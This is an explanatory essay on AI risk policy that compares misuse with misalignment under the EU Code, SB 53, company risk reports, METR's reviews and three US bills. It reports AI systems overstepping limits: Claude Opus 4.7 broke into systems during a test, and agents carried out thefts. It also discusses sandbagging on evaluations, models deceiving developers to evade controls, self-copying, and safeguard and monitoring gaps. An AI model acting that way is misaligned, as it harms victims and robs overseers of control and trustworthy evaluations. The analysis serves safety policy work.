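The EU Code also lists sources of risk under three headings. Capabilities are what a model can do, such as hacking or evading human oversight. Propensities are what it tends to do. BCLP, another law firm, lists the Code's examples as misalignment with human intent, unreliability, discriminatory bias and "lawlessness". Affordances, a term the Code uses more broadly than usual, are the circumstances in which a model operates, including the tools it can access, how closely people supervise it and how the company releases it.

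Three things contributed to the break-in by Claude Opus 4.7: the model could hack, it tended to assume that the exercise permitted the attack, and somebody had left it connected to the internet. Changing any one of these might have prevented the harm. A company can therefore start limiting internet access without first deciding whether the model or the people who set up the test were at fault.

The agents that robbed about 200 companies for extortionists also needed the ability to hack and a connection to their targets. The only tendency they may have needed was to follow instructions, not to steal, because the criminals had already decided on theft.

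The Code therefore only partly avoids the division between user and system. A harm of this kind requires a capability, an opportunity, and either a person who wants it or a model that tends towards it. The Code puts the model's tendencies under propensities, and the number, capacity and motivation of malicious actors under affordances. Classifying a thief's motive as an affordance of a model is odd, but it lets a provider assess thieves and misalignment together, and separate them only when choosing a safeguard that works against one and not the other.

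It can be hard to tell a capability from a propensity. A model that fails a hacking test may be unable to hack, or it may be sandbagging. If it is sandbagging, testers who assume it did its best will record a low capability and miss a worrying propensity. Conversely, a model that refuses to explain nerve gas may be able to explain it but tend not to. That tendency gives little protection once people have downloaded the model. The Code accounts for this by listing vulnerability to the removal of safeguards as another source of risk.

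### Harm without meaningful human oversight

SB 53 applies to risks that are foreseeable and material. As an analysis for the California State Assembly explains, a single incident must threaten to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or to cause more than $1 billion in property damage. *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* sets out what the model must also do, which is one of the following:

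- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with "no meaningful human oversight";
- evade the control of its developer or user.

The oversight clause depends on supervision, not on intention. Suppose a gang tells an agent to empty a bank's accounts and then leaves it unsupervised. The clause covers the theft, and it would also cover the same theft by an agent that nobody had told to steal. A court wouldn't have to decide whose intentions count, the question that caused so much trouble for the definitions of misuse and misalignment.

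However, if the gang approves every transfer, there is plenty of human oversight, and the clause may not apply no matter how much money is stolen. The Binance theft easily passed the $1 billion threshold, but the thieves seem to have directed it themselves, so it would probably fall outside the clause. The 2025 spying campaign is harder to judge because its operators made only a few important decisions per target, and it is debatable whether that was meaningful oversight.

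Legislators may have left out closely supervised crimes because criminal law already covers the people who commit them. But SB 53 is about what developers should prepare for, and a developer might be able to prevent a supervised attack too. Using supervision instead of intention as the test avoids disputes over borderline cases of intention, but creates disputes over how much supervision is enough.

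The comparison with human crimes also makes intention matter again, because theft and murder depend on a person's state of mind. A court has to imagine what a human in the model's place would have known and wanted. Someone who took a company's property in the honest belief that they had permission might not be guilty of theft. The clause names cyberattacks separately, so a court could often avoid the question of intention in a hacking case, but not if an agent persuaded someone to hand over money.

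The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) treats the two categories less evenly in its reporting rules. Developers must report harm from a catastrophic risk once it has happened. Even if nobody has been hurt, they must also report a model that deceives them to get around their controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, if the deception shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. They have no matching duty to report a customer who tried and failed to build a weapon, although a regulator might learn just as much from that.

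### Arguments about what should come first

The best reason to put misuse first is that it is already happening on a large scale. Criminals use AI for fraud and extortion, and states use it for spying. The threat may extend to weapons. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in a public reply to a critic that the company had seen and blocked potential attempts to misuse its models for biological weapons (reprinted in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz 2026). He cited these attempts and worrying results from uplift trials among his reasons for Anthropic's strict biological safeguards.

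Misuse is also possible with less capable models, because a person can do whatever the model can't. Suppose an attack has ten steps and fails if any step fails. In one version the model does all ten steps, and in the other a skilled person does five of them and never fails. The chances of success below use invented figures for the model's reliability.

| Model's chance of completing each step | A person does five steps | The model does all ten |
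|---|---|---|
| 70% | 17% | 3% |
| 95% | 77% | 60% |
| 99% | 95% | 90% |

The person's help makes success about six times as likely with the weakest model but makes hardly any difference with the strongest. The calculation assumes that the steps are independent and that nobody gets a second try. It also leaves out how often anyone would attempt the attack, which depends on criminals' motives in the misuse case and on the model's tendencies in the autonomous case. But it shows why dangerous misuse would come first, and why that is a poor reason to expect dangerous autonomy to come much later.

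AI has also caused harm that nobody intended. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes Anthropic's search for more break-ins like that of Claude Opus 4.7. A first search, of about 141,000 records, had missed one. A wider search covered 481 million records, mostly from tests and training, and picked out 9.2 million for closer reading. It found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. All four happened in tests from the same partner. The search did not cover the UK AI Security Institute's test of Mythos 5, which Anthropic assessed separately. We also can't compare these figures with the amount of misuse, because nobody has searched the world's computers for misuse in the same way.

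Both autonomy and misuse can cause harm that nobody could undo, which is a reason to give priority to some risks of each kind. People who would put autonomy first usually point to such harm. If a capable system copied itself to computers that its developer couldn't reach, switching off the original wouldn't stop the copies. Misuse could be as hard to reverse. An engineered pandemic would kill people whether a terrorist or an AI system released it, and a dictator with an obedient AI might be impossible to remove. Anthropic's risk report assesses irreversible threats separately from reversible ones.

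Another argument is that punishing users does nothing to deter an AI system. Fear of prison may stop a fraudster, but a user whose AI broke into a computer system to get the statistics they asked for had no harmful plan to abandon. The argument is right about users, but developers can still respond to fines and lawsuits, so punishment can help prevent autonomous harm if legislators aim it at developers.

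Preparation time is a more persuasive consideration, because misalignment can take longer to fix than misuse. A company can ban a criminal's account in an afternoon, but Anthropic couldn't trace Mythos 5's biased reasoning to a single cause. If alignment research takes years, developers have to start it well before misalignment becomes the larger danger.

Others would begin with what the two risks have in common. A model with greater capabilities or access to more tools is more useful to a criminal and more dangerous if it is misaligned. According to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, cybersecurity is the only area where a high capability triggers safeguards against both misuse and misalignment. A high capability in biology or chemistry triggers safeguards against misuse only. In August 2026, OpenAI had preliminary evidence that its upcoming model Astra might reach the highest threshold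 for cybersecurity. This evidence and the Hugging Face hack led the company to speed up its work on monitoring, alignment and containment.

Incentives are a shared cause too. Nathan Calvin, the critic Amodei was replying to, objected that Anthropic had dropped its commitment to slow down or stop on its own if it couldn't show that the risks were acceptable. Amodei defended the change as necessary flexibility, and argued that a company has far more influence on industry safety if its models are among the best. Whoever is right, a developer that fears falling behind has a reason to cut short its tests for both misuse and misalignment.

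Starting with shared causes has a drawback, because honest users need capable models too. A model that can find a security hole in a bank's software can also help the bank repair it. Limits on capability or access therefore hurt honest users, and a company that accepts those limits still has to divide the rest of its budget between work such as checking customers' identities and studying its model's goals.

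Which risk should come first may depend on whether the model has been released. Before release, the users are mostly the developer's own staff, whom it has vetted, but the model may have access to the company's code and computers. Anthropic concludes in its risk report that misalignment is more likely to cause a catastrophe through use inside the company than through customers' use. After release, millions of strangers use the model, and some of them are criminals. So it makes sense to concentrate on misalignment before letting a new model work widely inside the company, and on misuse before selling it. However, a model could also be misused before release by a spy on the staff or a thief who stole the weights.

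### What changes as models become more capable

Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) wrote in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* that the company's scaling policy had so far come into force mainly because of high-stakes misuse by people. They judged the risk from misalignment to be very low but not fully negligible. By August 2026 Anthropic had raised its rating of the misalignment risk to "low", according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The company also changed its rating for known kinds of chemical and biological weapon after discovering an eleven-month gap in the classifiers that screen for them. Safeguards against misuse can therefore fail for a long time without anyone noticing, even though misuse may be the more familiar problem.

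Anthropic gave several reasons for the "low" rating on misalignment. It thought its models were unlikely to be able to do serious damage without being caught. It expected little harm from the misalignment it knew about, considered severe hidden misalignment throughout a model very unlikely, and thought safeguards would probably prevent much of the remaining danger. It was less confident in those safeguards if a model were misaligned throughout.

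In October the evaluator METR assessed this argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because the safeguards or the alignment training had worked. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

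The review was fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from the internal version of the report, so they could check Anthropic's reasoning more thoroughly than its evidence. Anthropic could also veto publication, but it made no redactions and METR's conclusions did not change during the process, which makes the criticism more credible. The agreement that risk was low is still not an independent measurement.

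If METR is right, the rating depends mainly on the model's limited capability, which is the reason that will stop applying first. The developer therefore needs better evidence of alignment, or stronger safeguards, by the time that limit disappears.

A company may not notice when its models cross a risk threshold. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that the abilities that matter for AI research are growing quickly and becoming harder to measure. Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated R&D have saturated, meaning models now score too high for the tests to measure further gains. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), for which Anthropic shared extensive private data, METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but thought it plausible that the models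 of mid-July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Misuse remains as urgent as before, since a better model also gives criminals more help. But while models needed a lot of human help, a company could reasonably deal with criminals now and leave most of its work on misalignment for later, and that argument weakens as models improve. In the ten-step attack, it is sound when the model completes 70% of its steps and barely applies at 99%. In the meantime, safeguards that work against both dangers are worth building, whichever danger grows faster.

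### Three bills in Congress

American legislators are considering how much of this to leave to the companies. As of early December 2026, three proposals for regulating the most advanced models are before Congress. Hashim and colleagues report that each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, create a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

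The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the original bill in July with four colleagues. Obernolte's office describes it as a risk-based national framework in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). Trahan has since revised the bill, and Obernolte has not formally joined the new version. It would rely on independent organisations to check models and would set no binding federal safety standards.

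Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get a licence before releasing an advanced model. Independent organisations would again carry out the checks.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, goes furthest. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before deployment, even internal deployment, and would require models to meet government safety standards. It would also make developers liable for some of their models' unintended actions. A government centre for AI standards could limit how fast a company's models gain new capabilities and require "specified levels of meaningful human oversight". Hashim thinks this would in effect let the centre ban fully automated AI research.

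The timing of the checks affects which risks they can reduce. Approval before release can keep a dangerous model away from criminals, but it comes too late to stop an agent from causing harm inside the developer's laboratory. Tests before internal deployment come earlier, but even these might not have prevented the break-ins by Claude Opus 4.7, which happened during a test. Evaluators would therefore need rules for containing the models they examine. The SAFE AI Act's limits on the growth of capabilities would apply even earlier and address a cause of both misuse and autonomy risks.

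Hashim considers delay the draft's biggest problem. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately, but most other measures would take effect only after 18 months, a long wait given how fast AI is improving.
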